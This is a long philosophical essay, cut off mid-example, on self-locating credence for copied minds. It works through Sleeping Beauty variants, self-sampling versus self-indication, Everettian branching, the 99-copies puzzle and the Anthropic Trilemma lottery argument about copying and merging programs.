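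A harder case has infinitely many duplicates, numbered from zero upwards. If they all deserve equal credence, each must get zero, since any larger amount would add up to more than 1. But then the credences sum to zero, even though each duplicate is certain that it has one of the numbers. This violates countable additivity, the standard axiom that the probability that one of a countable list of exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Weatherson would rather give up Elga's principle than an inference that depends on the axiom. But the problem arises for any even distribution over an infinite list, and Bruno de Finetti rejected the axiom for that reason long before Elga wrote. The problem does not count against splitting credence evenly between Ruth's two instances.

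If the universe lasts long enough, random fluctuations may produce short-lived brains, known as Boltzmann brains, in exactly your present mental state. Chen (2020), in *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability*, notes that if you are equally likely to be any observer in that state, you are most likely a Boltzmann brain. He argues that, to avoid this sceptical conclusion, physicists who explain the direction of time by the special early state of the universe must also postulate that we live between the Big Bang and the first period of equilibrium. This amounts to giving unequal credence to similar centered worlds. But it risks another kind of scepticism, because Chen also shows that supporters of a rival theory could postulate a different bias, and that our evidence could not decide between the two.

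### The irrelevance of the distant environment

Sebens and Carroll (2015), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, argue for equal credence in a different way. They start from the idea that Dr Evil's credence that he is on the moon should not depend on what happens in the Earth's core or on Neptune, provided that those events don't affect him or Dup and don't create another duplicate. If a third laboratory on Neptune held another duplicate, Dr Evil could not rule out being on Neptune. But if he had to keep his credences in the first two laboratories unchanged, he would have none left for the third.

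The principle so far allows Dr Evil to divide his credence in any proportion, as long as he keeps to that proportion whatever happens elsewhere. Sebens and Carroll therefore strengthen it by adding that where and when each laboratory exists should not matter either. For example, Dr Evil's credence should be the same whether the philosophers build the replica in America or in Japan.

Now suppose the two laboratories match in every physical detail, and imagine swapping them. Moving a laboratory should not change Dr Evil's credence that he is in it, so his credence that he is in the lunar laboratory should stay the same once that laboratory stands on Earth. But the swap leaves the world just as it was. His credence that he is in the laboratory on the moon must therefore equal his credence that he is in the one on Earth, and each must be one half. With more duplicates, one can swap them two at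 a time.

This proof covers fewer cases than Elga's principle, because the laboratories must be physically identical and not merely feel the same to the people inside. Ruth's instances meet that condition if the operator runs them on identical machines. The main assumption is that location does not matter, which someone who thinks the original is privileged would reject. Sebens and Carroll admit that so quick a proof may make readers doubt the principle. But it is clear what a doubter has to deny. Sebens and Carroll also point out that Elga relies on a similar assumption when he assumes an extra coin toss would not affect Al's credence about who he is.

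### When a coin decides the number of copies

Elga's principle does not settle what to believe when the number of copies is uncertain, because it compares only individuals in the same possible world. Suppose the operator tosses a fair coin while Ruth is halted. If it lands heads, the operator restarts her on the first machine only. If it lands tails, the operator also copies her onto a second machine and starts both. Ruth knows the plan but not the result, and every instance wakes with the camera off. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

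This is a copying version of the Sleeping Beauty problem. In the original, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. Elga argued in 2000 that when she wakes, her credence in heads should be 1/3, and David Lewis replied that it should be 1/2.

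The argument for 1/2 is that Ruth knew beforehand that the coin was fair and that at least one instance of her would wake whatever happened. She learns nothing new by waking, so she should not change her mind about the coin.

To argue for 1/3, suppose Ruth learns that she is on the first machine. The operator starts that machine whichever way the coin lands, and could even toss the coin after starting it, so her credence in heads should then be 1/2. This makes "heads, first machine" as likely as "tails, first machine". By Elga's principle, "tails, first machine" is as likely as "tails, second machine". All three cases are therefore equally likely, and only one is a heads case, so before she learns which machine she is on, her credence in heads should be 1/3.

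| What might be true when Ruth wakes | Credence if heads gets 1/2 | Credence if heads gets 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, first machine | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails, first machine | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, second machine | 1/4 | 1/3 |

In Wei Dai's question from 1997, the volunteer is duplicated if the coin lands heads rather than tails. A volunteer who wakes in this experiment should assign a probability of 1/4 or 1/3 to being the clone, depending on which side of the debate is right.

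Repeating the experiment does not settle the dispute. In a thousand runs, about 500 instances wake after heads and 1,000 after tails, so an instance that bets at odds based on a 1/3 chance of heads breaks even in the long run. A defender of 1/2 can reply that half the runs still come up heads, and that tails just causes two instances to place the same bet.

Jones and Müller describe an analogy by Groisman that helps to explain the disagreement. You toss a fair coin and put one green ball in a box if it lands heads, or two red balls if it lands tails. After many tosses, about a third of the balls are green, so a ball drawn at random has about a 1/3 chance of being green. Groisman concludes that 1/2 and 1/3 are answers to different questions, one about the toss and the other about the waking. But if you draw a ball after a single toss, the chance of green is 1/2, since the box is equally likely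 to contain one green ball or two red ones. Ruth's answer depends on whether she should think of herself as a ball drawn after one toss or after many.

### Two sampling rules

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the two ways of reasoning their usual names. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person should reason as if she were a random member of her reference class, a suitable group of observers in whichever world is actual. Ruth gives heads and tails a credence of 1/2 each, then splits the tails half equally between the two instances. Under the self-indication assumption, a person should also weight each world by the number of observers in it who might be her. Tails produces twice as many Ruths as heads, so the odds of tails to heads rise from 1:1 to 2:1, and heads gets a credence of 1/3.

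Self-sampling gives 1/2 only if Ruth's reference class contains only the instances in the experiment. If it also includes eight outsiders, one of the nine observers is a Ruth on heads, and two of the ten are on tails. Her credence in heads is then (1/9) / (1/9 + 2/10), or about 0.36, and approaches 1/3 as the number of outsiders grows. There is no agreed rule for choosing the class.

The best-known problem with self-sampling is that it leads to the doomsday argument, which Brandon Carter and John Leslie developed. Suppose you think it equally likely that there will be 200 billion humans in all of history or 200 trillion, and you learn that you are among the first 200 billion. You were certain to be among them if the total is 200 billion, but had only a one in a thousand chance if it is 200 trillion. You should now be about 99.9% sure that humanity will end early, based only on when you were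 born.

The same thing happens to Ruth. If she learns that she is on the first machine, her credence in heads rises from 1/2 to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4), or 2/3. If the operator had planned to run a million instances on tails, it would rise to over 99.9999%. If the operator hadn't tossed the coin yet, Ruth would then be nearly certain that a fair coin was about to land heads. Some philosophers say she should stay at 1/2, but they have to give up the usual rule for updating on new information.

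Self-indication avoids this, because an instance that learns she is on the first machine always ends up at 1/2. But it has its own problem before she learns that. If tails leads to a million instances, a newly woken Ruth should be almost certain that a fair coin landed tails. In Bostrom's best-known example, physicists have two cosmological theories that fit the evidence equally well, one with a trillion trillion observers and the other with a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run an experiment that would decide between the theories. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because the second theory is already a trillion times more likely.

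A quantum version of Sleeping Beauty supports the answer 1/3, but only because it changes the problem. Sebens and Carroll replace the coin with a measurement whose two results both occur, in different branches of the universe with equal quantum weight. All three wakings then exist, and Sebens and Carroll's principle gives each a credence of 1/3. With an ordinary coin, only one result occurs, and neither this principle nor Elga's compares Ruth's instances across the two possible worlds.

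Weatherson describes an extreme case in which chance determines the number of copies. Dr Evil rolls a die and tortures Odysseus if it lands six. Otherwise he releases Odysseus and makes two duplicates of him as he was before the roll. Dr Evil then rolls again, and either tortures both duplicates or releases them and makes two more of each, repeating this until the die lands six. Each Odysseus might put his chance of torture at one in six, since that is the chance that the next roll lands six. But if there are three Odysseuses in total, Dr Evil tortures two, and if there are seven, he tortures four. However many there are, more than half are tortured, so each might equally conclude that his chance is above one half.

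The second calculation follows self-sampling, since it averages over the possible totals. The first matches the answer self-indication would give for an Odysseus who knew his place in the sequence. But self-indication cannot give a proper distribution over all the places, because each generation has on average 5/3 as many members as the last, so the expected number of Odysseuses is infinite. If Dr Evil had to stop after a fixed number of rolls, and released everyone if no six had come up, self-indication would give exactly one sixth. Self-sampling would still give more than one half if the limit were high enough.

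## What to expect before one is copied

The indifference principle applies once several instances exist and each can wonder which one she is. Before the copying, there is only one Ruth, and she knows everything that will happen. Yet it still seems natural for her to ask which colour she will see.

Philosophers of physics have argued at length about such questions because of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957. According to this interpretation, every possible result of a measurement occurs in its own branch of the universe, and the observer divides into successors who see different results. If that is right, people divide all the time, and its defenders have to explain how a result that is certain to occur can have a probability of one half.

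### Nothing, both or one

Saunders, in *Time, Quantum Mechanics, and Probability*, considers three things that a person might expect before dividing. Ruth might expect no experience at all, to see both colours, or to see one of them without knowing which. Saunders finds the first option implausible, for Parfit's reason that a double success is hardly a failure. He rejects the second because the successors do not share a mind, so nobody will see both walls at once. That leaves the third option, and if the division is symmetrical, Ruth has no reason to favour either successor and should treat the two as equally likely.

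He illustrates this with a man who divides in two, under a law that makes the first successor to wake the legal heir. The man can't tell beforehand whether he will keep his property. Afterwards one successor is pleased and the other is sorry, and both remember wondering about it.

The philosopher Barry Loewer had argued that probability requires a fact the person doesn't know, and this man knows everything that will happen. Saunders replies that each successor learns something on waking. He admits that Loewer's condition could be tightened to require that the fact exist before the division, which would leave the man with nothing to be uncertain about. But the tightened condition would also rule out chance in Loewer's own theory, in which random events settle a mind's future only as they happen.

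### Successors to care about

Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, gives a fourth answer. Ruth should expect with certainty to see red, and also expect with certainty to see green. She should not expect to see both, because no successor will. Greaves holds that a person will see something if any of her successors sees it, so Ruth will see each colour. The argument is about quantum measurements, but Greaves points out that it applies equally to someone whose brain a surgeon divides.

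Saunders could answer that this misses what anticipation is like, since nobody can anticipate two incompatible experiences at once. Greaves agrees that there is a sense in which Ruth should expect red or green but not both, because each successor will truthfully report seeing only one colour. But she denies that this makes Ruth uncertain. To be uncertain, Ruth would have to think there is a fact she doesn't know, and because she has two successors, there is no fact about what her only successor will see. Similarly, an electron often has no exact position, and a physicist who knows this should stop asking where exactly it is. Ruth should instead ask what each successor will see, which she already knows.

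I find it hard to see how the example of the heir could count against this. Each successor wakes without knowing which of the two he is, and then finds out. This self-locating ignorance began after the division, so it does not show that the original man was ignorant of anything. However, Greaves relies on the premise, which Saunders shares, that once the physical facts are settled there is no further fact about which successor is the same person as the original. Someone who believes that Ruth has a soul, which can go to only one of the two machines, can still say that Ruth doesn't know which one it will go to.

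Even if Ruth has nothing to be uncertain about, she still has to decide how much to care about each successor when their interests conflict. Suppose she cares about the red instance to degree *p* and about the green instance to degree 1 − *p*. Somebody offers her a ticket that costs each successor *p* dollars and pays $1 to the red instance only. The red instance gains 1 − *p* dollars and the green instance loses *p* dollars. Weighted by how much Ruth cares about each instance, the gain and the loss both equal *p*(1 − *p*), so she is indifferent to the offer. An ordinary gambler who gave red a probability of *p* would be indifferent at the same price. Ruth can therefore use degrees of caring in place of probabilities when she makes decisions, and Greaves suggests that one might even define these degrees by the bets a person would accept.

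This arithmetic assumes that Ruth values each successor's fate separately. Wallace's unpublished paper *Three kinds of branching universe* (2005) reports a doubt that Elga raised in a seminar. Someone who would rather be a physicist than a musician might still prefer one successor of each kind to two physicists. Wallace does not share this preference and thinks it matters only in rather contrived cases. He warns that he may no longer endorse the paper.

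We still need to find the right proportions. In quantum mechanics, the theory assigns a number to each branch, and Greaves thinks that a person should care about her successors in proportion to those numbers. Copying a program supplies no such numbers, but we can adapt Wallace's argument for equal shares to Ruth. Suppose she must choose whether the red or the green instance will receive a banknote, and the operator will then erase every trace of the colours and of her choice before anyone can spend it. Whatever she chooses, one instance will have a banknote and the other will not, and they will otherwise be alike. If she cares only about what happens once the money is usable, she has no reason to prefer either choice, so she must care about the two instances equally. Wallace adds that the erasure is not essential, because neither successor minds whether she remembers such details. If Ruth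 cared especially about the instance on her old machine, she could resist the argument, because erasing memories does not change which machine an instance runs on.

### Uncertainty that comes too late

Ridley (2025), in *Many Retrocausal Worlds*, describes a compromise that the physicist Lev Vaidman defends. On this view, an observer has no uncertainty before the measurement, but she is uncertain after it until she looks at the result. For Ruth, this would be while her successors are awake with their cameras off. The philosopher David Albert objects that such uncertainty comes "too late in the game". People use probabilities to predict what they will observe, and Ruth wants her answer before the operator copies her.

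One reply is that Ruth can plan now for the uncertainty her successors will have. Greaves points out that Ruth can't adopt their credences in advance, because each will be wondering which of two instances she is, and Ruth is not yet either. But a principle about plans may still apply. If Ruth knows what it will be rational to choose later, and will learn nothing relevant in the meantime, she should plan to choose it. With the cameras off, each successor would pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if she is in the red room, so Ruth should set the same limit beforehand. Greaves accepts this argument but thinks it hides the real reason for the plan, which is that Ruth cares about both successors.

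The reply answers Albert's objection as far as decisions go, but it doesn't give Ruth herself anything to be uncertain about. It also depends on when the cameras are switched on, which should not matter. If the operator switched them on before the instances woke, neither instance would ever be uncertain, yet it would be strange if Ruth then had to bet differently.

Another way to restore uncertainty before the copying is to say there were two people all along. David Lewis thought of a person as extended through time, so two people can share their early years as two roads share a stretch before a fork. Ruth could then wonder which of the two she is. Ridley prefers to say the two worlds were separate from the start, though exactly alike until the measurement.

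Ridley's version is hard to apply to a copied program, since before the copying there is one machine running one program. Lewis's version does apply, but it requires a great many people. Saunders complained in 1998 that if everyone divides at each of *N* divisions, there must be 2ᴺ individuals at the start, or more than a million for twenty divisions. (Ridley reports that Saunders later came to favour the view that the worlds were separate all along.) The number of people would also depend on the future. If the operator copies Ruth next year, there have been two of her since she was born. When she asks which one she is, both ask with a single thought, so it is unclear whose question it is.

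### When chance decides the number of copies

Jones and Müller derive a rule for cases where chance decides how many successors a person will have. In their setup, a random process has several possible outcomes. Outcome *i* has chance *pᵢ*, and if it occurs, Freya will end up as *mᵢ* instances. Elga's principle does not apply directly when the number of instances is uncertain, so they imagine a large crowd of Freyas.

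1. The experimenters first make *N* copies of Freya, where *N* is very large, and run the process separately for each.
2. By the law of large numbers, outcome *i* almost certainly occurs for about *Npᵢ* of them.
3. Each of these becomes *mᵢ* instances, so about *Nmᵢpᵢ* instances see outcome *i*.
4. The total number of instances is now practically fixed, so Freya can divide her expectation equally among them. Her probability of seeing outcome *i* is *Nmᵢpᵢ* divided by the sum of the corresponding figures for all the outcomes. *N* cancels, which leaves a probability proportional to *mᵢpᵢ*.
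5. The experimenters now tell each of the original *N* Freyas her number before the process runs. All of them face the same procedure, so Jones and Müller assume that this makes no difference to what she should expect. They call the assumption "no update on irrelevant information".
6. A Freya who knows her number faces a single run of the process, just as she would if nobody had made the crowd. The rule therefore holds for one Freya too.

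For example, suppose red has a 10% chance and leads to three instances, while green has a 90% chance and leads to one. Out of 1,000 Freyas, about 100 get red and become 300 instances, and about 900 get green and remain 900. Since 300 of the 1,200 instances see red, Freya should anticipate red with probability 1/4. Jones and Müller consider only cases in which a person can expect to go on having experiences, so the rule is not meant for outcomes that leave no instance.

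The figures are the ones the self-indication assumption would give someone who had already woken. Anyone who prefers the answer 1/2 in the copying version of Sleeping Beauty will therefore object to some step, most naturally one of the last two. If Freya reasons as a random member of the group who might be her, learning her number removes most of the crowd from that group, and her expectation does change. If she keeps the whole crowd in the group, her expectation stays the same when she learns her number, but it would be different if the crowd did not exist, so the crowd does not show what a single Freya should expect.

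### Freya, Wigner and one coin

Jones and Müller use the rule in a second thought experiment. The experimenters put Freya and her colleague Wigner to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands tails, one Freya and one Wigner wake. If it lands heads, *M* instances of Freya wake, but only one Wigner. Nobody can tell on waking how many Freyas there are.

Freya's share for tails is 1 × 1/2 and her share for heads is *M* × 1/2, so her probability of tails is 1/(*M* + 1). That is 1/3 if *M* is 2 and 1/100 if *M* is 99. Wigner's probability of tails is 1/2, because there is one of him either way.

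To show what this means for bets, Jones and Müller imagine the experiment running in many laboratories, with a bookmaker selling tickets for 66 cents that pay $1 on heads. (One sentence of the paper has the ticket pay on tails, but the calculation requires heads.) With 1,000 laboratories and *M* equal to 2, about 1,000 instances of Freya wake after heads and gain 34 cents each, or $340 in total. About 500 wake after tails and lose 66 cents each, or $330. The Wigners would gain only $170 and lose $330, so Freya should buy the ticket but Wigner should not.

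Jones and Müller also check that the rule gives consistent results for any number of laboratories. The simplest case has two laboratories, with *M* equal to 2:

| Number of heads | Chance | Instances of Freya | Freya's probability for this number | Share of instances that see tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/6 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1/3 | 0 |

The fourth column is the chance multiplied by the number of instances, scaled so that the column adds up to 1. Freya's total probability of tails is 1/6 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3, the same as with a single laboratory. Jones and Müller prove that this probability is always 1/(*M* + 1), though they can't rule out a conflict in some more complicated experiment.

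With a single laboratory, any Freya who wakes sees heads exactly when Wigner does. The two have the same information and use the same theory, but if *M* is 99, Freya is 99% sure of heads while Wigner thinks it no more likely than tails. This violates an assumption that Jones and Müller call probabilistic consistency. Under this assumption, if Wigner is certain that Freya, who has the same information and theory, is pretty sure of something, he should be able to conclude that he is pretty sure of it too. Their Theorem 1 states that the indifference principle, no update on irrelevant information, and probabilistic consistency can't all hold in this experiment.

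Someone who gives up the indifference principle needs another way to divide probability among the copies. Müller's proposal treats Freya's memory as a string of bits and gives higher probability to futures that continue its patterns. If the string were a long run of 1s, she should be almost certain of more 1s. But giving up equal shares does not by itself remove the conflict, which arises under any rule that makes Freya's probability depend on *M* while Wigner's does not. To avoid it, she would have to regard heads and tails as equally likely even if heads led to a million instances of her, which defenders of 1/2 in Sleeping Beauty may accept.

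If we give up "no update on irrelevant information", Freya's expectation can shift when she learns her number, whatever the number is. Suppose *M* is 2 and her probability of heads is 2/3 before she learns it and 1/2 afterwards. She would pay 66 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, then sell it for 51 cents as soon as she heard any number. She would lose 15 cents however the coin landed, and she could have predicted the loss.

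If we give up probabilistic consistency, no single probability distribution can describe what both people will see. In one laboratory, "Freya sees tails" and "Wigner sees tails" are true in the same circumstances, so any shared distribution would have to give them the same probability. Without that consistency, Freya and Wigner could no longer pool their forecasts in the usual way. Jones and Müller suggest that this is less paradoxical if each is asking "Will I find myself in a world where the coin shows heads?", since "I" refers to a different person in each case.

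That seems a fair answer before the toss. Freya can agree with Wigner that the coin has an even chance of landing heads and still differ from him in how strongly she expects to wake up after heads. The answer works less well once they are awake, because both can then ask whether the coin *did* land heads. That is an ordinary question about the world, and its answer is the same for both of them.

### Ninety-nine copies

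In these experiments everyone sleeps until the copying is over. A contributor to the forum debate describes a case where the copying happens in stages instead. The law allows each person up to a hundred instances, but all the property belongs to the original. You order 99 copies, hoping to find at the end that you are the original. A company makes them one after another, always from the original, and tells each copy its number before making the next.

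After the first copying, you seem to have one chance in two of being the original. If you are, you face the same odds at the second copying, and so on, so your chance of being the original after all 99 is 0.5⁹⁹, or about one in 6 × 10²⁹. For a higher fee, the company will make all the copies at once, which seems to give you one chance in a hundred. You pay the fee and turn out to be the original. A friend then discovers that the machine actually makes the copies one after another, taking nearly three milliseconds for each, and tells you that your chance was 0.5⁹⁹ after all.

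Suppose the company makes two copies of the original, one after the other. If expectation halves each time, the first copy gets 1/2, and the second copy and the original get 1/4 each. If the company makes both copies at once, each of the three gets 1/3. The results differ because the halving method assumes that every copying divides expectation evenly between the two instances it produces, regardless of what happens to either of them later.

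Copying in stages can still give 1/100, but only if you divide expectation unevenly. The first copying must leave the original with 99/100, the second must leave 98/99 of that, and so on until the last leaves 1/2 of what remains. The product 99/100 × 98/99 × … × 1/2 is 1/100. But then you should be 99% sure that you will not wake as copy one, only because the company plans to make another 98 copies. If it went bankrupt after making the first, 1/2 would have been right. Saunders objects for this reason to counting all the final histories as equally likely, since nobody could then weigh his immediate successors without knowing about every later division. In a two-stage case like the one above, he accepts 1/4 rather than 1/3.

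Wallace shows that the two methods lead to conflicting bets. Suppose a universe splits into a heads branch and a tails branch, and the heads branch then splits again. Equal division at each split gives heads a probability of 1/2. If the same three branches come from a single three-way split, heads gets 2/3. But someone who can't spend his winnings until all the splitting is over has the same three successors either way, apart from details he doesn't care about. He should therefore value a bet on heads equally in both cases. Wallace concludes that in a universe consisting only of branches, no betting policy can satisfy all the principles that seem rational.

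His remedy is to give each branch a weight and require the weights of the later branches to add up to the weight of the branch they came from. If heads and tails weigh 1/2 each and heads splits evenly, the three final branches weigh 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. They can't also weigh 1/3 each, so the conflict disappears. But it is not obvious why anybody should care about these weights. Wallace imagines a dial that shows the weight of one's own branch, and asks what difference the reading could make to anyone's hopes and fears. The company's customer has a further problem, because copying a program doesn't obviously give the copies weights.

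Some commenters on the case count the instances that exist at the end, which gives 1/3 after two copies. One correctly points out that 0.5⁹⁹ would be right if the company copied every instance at every stage, because there would then be 2⁹⁹ instances. In that case the two methods agree.

Another commenter follows what the original knows at each stage. When the company tells a new copy its number, the instance that hears nothing can infer that she is the original. Her credence returns to 1, then falls to 1/2 at the next copying, so it never gets near 0.5⁹⁹. But the customer wanted to know, before the first copying, what to expect at the end, and this account only describes her beliefs along the way. One commenter is certain of being the original and also certain of being the copy, which is the same answer Greaves gives. Another, who believes in physical continuity, says that the original remains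 the original.

It is also doubtful that anyone could take a probability as small as 0.5⁹⁹ seriously. One commenter observes that a sane person who experienced something she had considered that unlikely should conclude that she had misunderstood the situation. Under the halving method, every customer's original would have to conclude this, although nothing unusual had happened to her. This counts against the method, but not decisively, because someone always has to be the original, just as someone usually wins a lottery.

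The principle about plans suggests that the right credence depends on when the instances wake. If all hundred sleep until the end, each should have a credence of 1/100 that she is the original, and the customer should plan her bets accordingly. If the original and the new copy wake after each copying, unsure which is which, the same reasoning supports halving the chance each time. Three milliseconds is too short for anyone to wonder about anything, so the friend would be wrong about the faster machine. But there is no exact length of time at which wondering becomes possible, and it is hard to believe that a few moments awake between copyings could reduce a chance of 1/100 to 0.5⁹⁹.

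The contributor who devised the case concludes that anticipation is not a fundamental feature of the world. The case causes less trouble for someone who thinks about how much to care about each instance rather than which one she will be. If she cares equally about all hundred final instances, then before the first copying, 99 of them depend on what happens to the original and only one depends on copy one, so she can reasonably give the original's interests 99 times as much weight. It is much harder to see why she should consider waking up as the original 99 times as likely as waking up as copy one.

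## The argument that copying and merging can win a lottery

Ruth might hope to use copying to get the future she wants. If what she should expect depends on how many of her successors see each outcome, she could have an operator make extra copies of her only when something good happens. She could then expect the good outcome more strongly, and the operator could merge the copies afterwards so that one Ruth was left to enjoy it.

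### How the argument developed

Dai (1997), in *copying related probability question*, posted the puzzle about duplicating a volunteer after heads to the Extropians list, a mailing list about future technology. Dai asked how likely it was that the volunteer was the clone, that the coin had landed heads, and that it had landed heads if she knew she was the original. Yudkowsky answered the next day that heads had a probability of 1/2 on waking and 1/3 if she knew she was the original, the same values that self-sampling gives.

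Dai preferred to give heads a probability of 2/3 on waking and 1/2 once the volunteer learns she is the original. Suppose the experimenter tells a volunteer that she is the original and that, if the coin landed heads, somebody boiled a glass of water while she slept. She should still think heads has an even chance. Dai argued that it can make no difference to her if heads led to a duplicate in another room instead. The 2/3 on waking then follows by the same steps as the answer 1/3 in the copying version of Sleeping Beauty, where tails leads to the extra copy. But Dai admitted that both sets of answers looked odd. Under Dai's answers, a volunteer falls asleep thinking heads has an even chance and wakes up thinking it twice as likely as tails, only because the experimenter would have copied her after heads.

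Nick Bostrom remarked in the same discussion that the question was closely related to the doomsday argument, and he later showed how people might seem to exploit that kind of reasoning. In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, Bostrom (2001) imagines that Adam and Eve are the only people so far and know that if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants. A serpent tells them not to worry about pregnancy. Suppose they use the self-sampling assumption, with every human who will ever live in their reference class. The chance of being one of the first two humans is one in ten billion if a child would bring the total to 20 billion, and 100% if they have no child. So even if ordinary medical evidence gives Eve a 50% chance of becoming pregnant, she should think the chance is about one in ten billion.

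Adam then finds a use for this. He and Eve have a foolproof way of conceiving, and they firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. Suppose such a deer passes on one morning in ten thousand. "Deer, no child" starts with a probability of 10⁻⁴, which they don't reduce, because in that case they are certain to be the first two people. "No deer, child" starts at nearly 1, but they must multiply it by 10⁻¹⁰. The deer is then a million times more likely to appear than not, so Adam can confidently wait for it. Eve applies the same method to the past. Adam has already shuffled a pack of cards, and if she resolves to have a child unless the queen of spades is on top, she can be almost sure that it is.

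Bostrom concludes only that Adam would have grounds to *believe* that a deer was coming, not that Adam has magical powers. He argues that someone who accepts self-sampling can still deny that the deer would have kept turning up if Adam had tried this. He also suggests that the cases may be a reason not to put every observer in the same reference class.

In the Garden of Eden case, the extra people make an event less likely because Adam and Eve already know that they are the first two. Ruth's extra people have the opposite effect because they are her own successors, and before the copying she doesn't know which of them, if any, she will turn out to be.

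Yudkowsky introduced merging in his story about the flat-brained Ebborians. One of them imagines splitting into 500,000 brains that wake in green rooms and three much thicker ones that wake in red rooms. He would expect to see green. But if the green brains then rejoin to make one Ebborian, and the red brains another, he seems to have put nearly all his expectation on the green room, although only one of the two remaining Ebborians is there. He realises that he could win any lottery that involved splitting him into pieces. Another Ebborian asks whether he has refuted his own theory, and he replies that he isn't sure the conclusion is wrong.

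### The procedure and its premises

*The Anthropic Trilemma* describes the version for computer programs. Ruth buys a ticket in a billion-to-one lottery, and the operator halts her program just before the draw. If the ticket loses, the operator restarts her. If it wins, the operator runs a trillion instances of her for ten seconds, each in front of a screen that says "You won!", then halts them, merges them into one and restarts her.

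The draw depends on a quantum event, so according to the many-worlds interpretation every ticket wins in some branch, and both the winning and the losing instances of Ruth exist. With an ordinary lottery, Ruth would have to compare instances in different possible worlds, as in the copying version of Sleeping Beauty. Anyone who answers 1/2 there could refuse to give the trillion winners more weight than a single winner.

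The argument needs several premises:

1. A program can have experiences, and it can survive being halted, copied and restarted.
2. Every instance that the operator makes from Ruth is equally her successor.
3. Identical instances count separately, so a trillion of them have a trillion times the weight of one.
4. To find out what she should anticipate at a given time, Ruth multiplies the chance of each outcome by the number of instances that will then be experiencing it, and divides her anticipation in those proportions.
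5. Merging identical instances kills nobody, and each of them continues as the merged instance.
6. An instance that has won will still have won ten seconds later, and the usual rules of probability connect what Ruth expects at different times.

Consider what Ruth should expect five seconds after waking. Winning has a chance of 10⁻⁹ and leads to 10¹² instances, which gives it a weight of 1,000. Losing has a chance of almost 1 and leads to one instance, so it has a weight of almost exactly 1. Her probability of winning is therefore about 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. The figure depends on how many instances the operator makes:

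| Instances after a win | Weight of winning | Weight of losing | Probability of winning at five seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000001 | 1 | One in a billion |
| A million | 0.001 | 1 | 0.1% |
| A billion | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| A trillion | 1,000 | 1 | 99.9% |

Running a trillion instances for ten seconds takes as much processing as running one instance for about 317,000 years. But the operator does this only if Ruth wins, so the average over all the branches is equivalent to running one instance for 10,000 seconds, or under three hours.

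At fifteen seconds, the operator has merged the winners, so there is one instance of Ruth in the winning branch and one in each losing branch. If she counts again, winning has a weight of 10⁻⁹ and losing a weight of almost 1. Her probability of having won is therefore back to one in a billion, even though none of the trillion winners has lost anything in the meantime.

### Why this is troubling

Every instance here that believes it has won is right, unlike Ruth when her memory of a win was implanted. The operator has not tampered with anyone's memories or the lottery machine. Someone who watched a billion branches would see Ruth win in one of them, just as if she had bought her ticket and never been copied.

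*Killing Science Fiction* (2019) tells a lottery story in which the interference is easier to see. A man with a ticket watches the six numbers drawn on television. He cares only about the future conscious state in which he sees his own numbers win. The story assumes that somebody could create this state directly, before the draw. In one version, the man's experience up to the last moment does not fit with a win, and he seems to need some kind of memory modification to reach one. The story is part of an argument that nobody can copy conscious states at all. But a reader could object to this story without denying that minds can be copied, because in it someone creates a winner's mind before anyone has won, whereas Ruth's operator copies only an instance whose ticket has already won.

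If the argument is sound, Ruth can test it, though only for herself. If she tries it and loses, she has good reason to side with common sense, because losing was almost certain according to common sense but had a probability of only about one in a thousand according to the argument. If she wins, she has overwhelming evidence for the argument. Her friend Tom, who sits beside the machines, learns nothing either way, because his chance of seeing her win is one in a billion on both views. This is the same disagreement as the one between Freya and Wigner, on a larger scale. In all but one of every billion branches, there will also be a Ruth with good evidence that the argument is wrong, which is awkward for the argument.

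*The Anthropic Trilemma* considers five responses:

- One could accept that the procedure works.
- One could say, with Bostrom, that Ruth should expect to have won at five seconds and to have lost at fifteen.
- One could deny that there is a fact about which later experiences will be Ruth's.
- One could deny that identical copies add any weight.
- One could look for a rule like the one in quantum mechanics, where splitting and merging leave the total weight unchanged.

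Yudkowsky still calls it a trilemma, partly because he doubts that denying weight to identical copies would solve the problem. If we accept the result or adopt Bostrom's answer, extra copies still make Ruth more likely to see a win at five seconds. The two options differ on what happens to her expectation when the copies merge.

### Accepting that it works

Two people can use the procedure at once without obvious contradiction. Suppose Ruth and Tom are both programs and hold different tickets, only one of which can win in any branch. Each arranges to have a trillion instances after a win, and each is 99.9% sure of winning. In the branch where Ruth wins, there are a trillion happy Ruths and one disappointed Tom. In the branch where Tom wins, the reverse is true. Yudkowsky imagines a defender who sees nothing wrong with people sending their futures into different realities, but Yudkowsky himself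 is reluctant to agree.

The merger is the harder part for the defender to explain. Ten seconds of joy are not worth much, and Ruth wants to still be rich at the end of the week. To keep her expectation of that at 99.9%, the defender has to say that the merged instance inherits the combined weight of the trillion instances. But the merged Ruth could be identical, bit for bit, to a Ruth who won without any copying, and run on the same kind of machine, yet have a trillion times the weight. Ruth could also increase her weight without a lottery, by having the operator copy and merge her every morning. It is hard to see what this weight could be, since it would leave no trace in her mind or her machine.

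Miller and Turchin take the possibility of such effects more seriously than most. They think Yudkowsky's problem comes down to a choice between accepting something very strange and giving up either consistent probabilities or the idea that a person continues over time. They compare it with a case based on quantum immortality, the idea that a person should always expect to find herself in a branch where she survives. A man guesses the tenth digit of π, which he doesn't know, and goes to sleep. An experimenter then tosses seven quantum coins and kills him unless his guess was right or all seven land heads.

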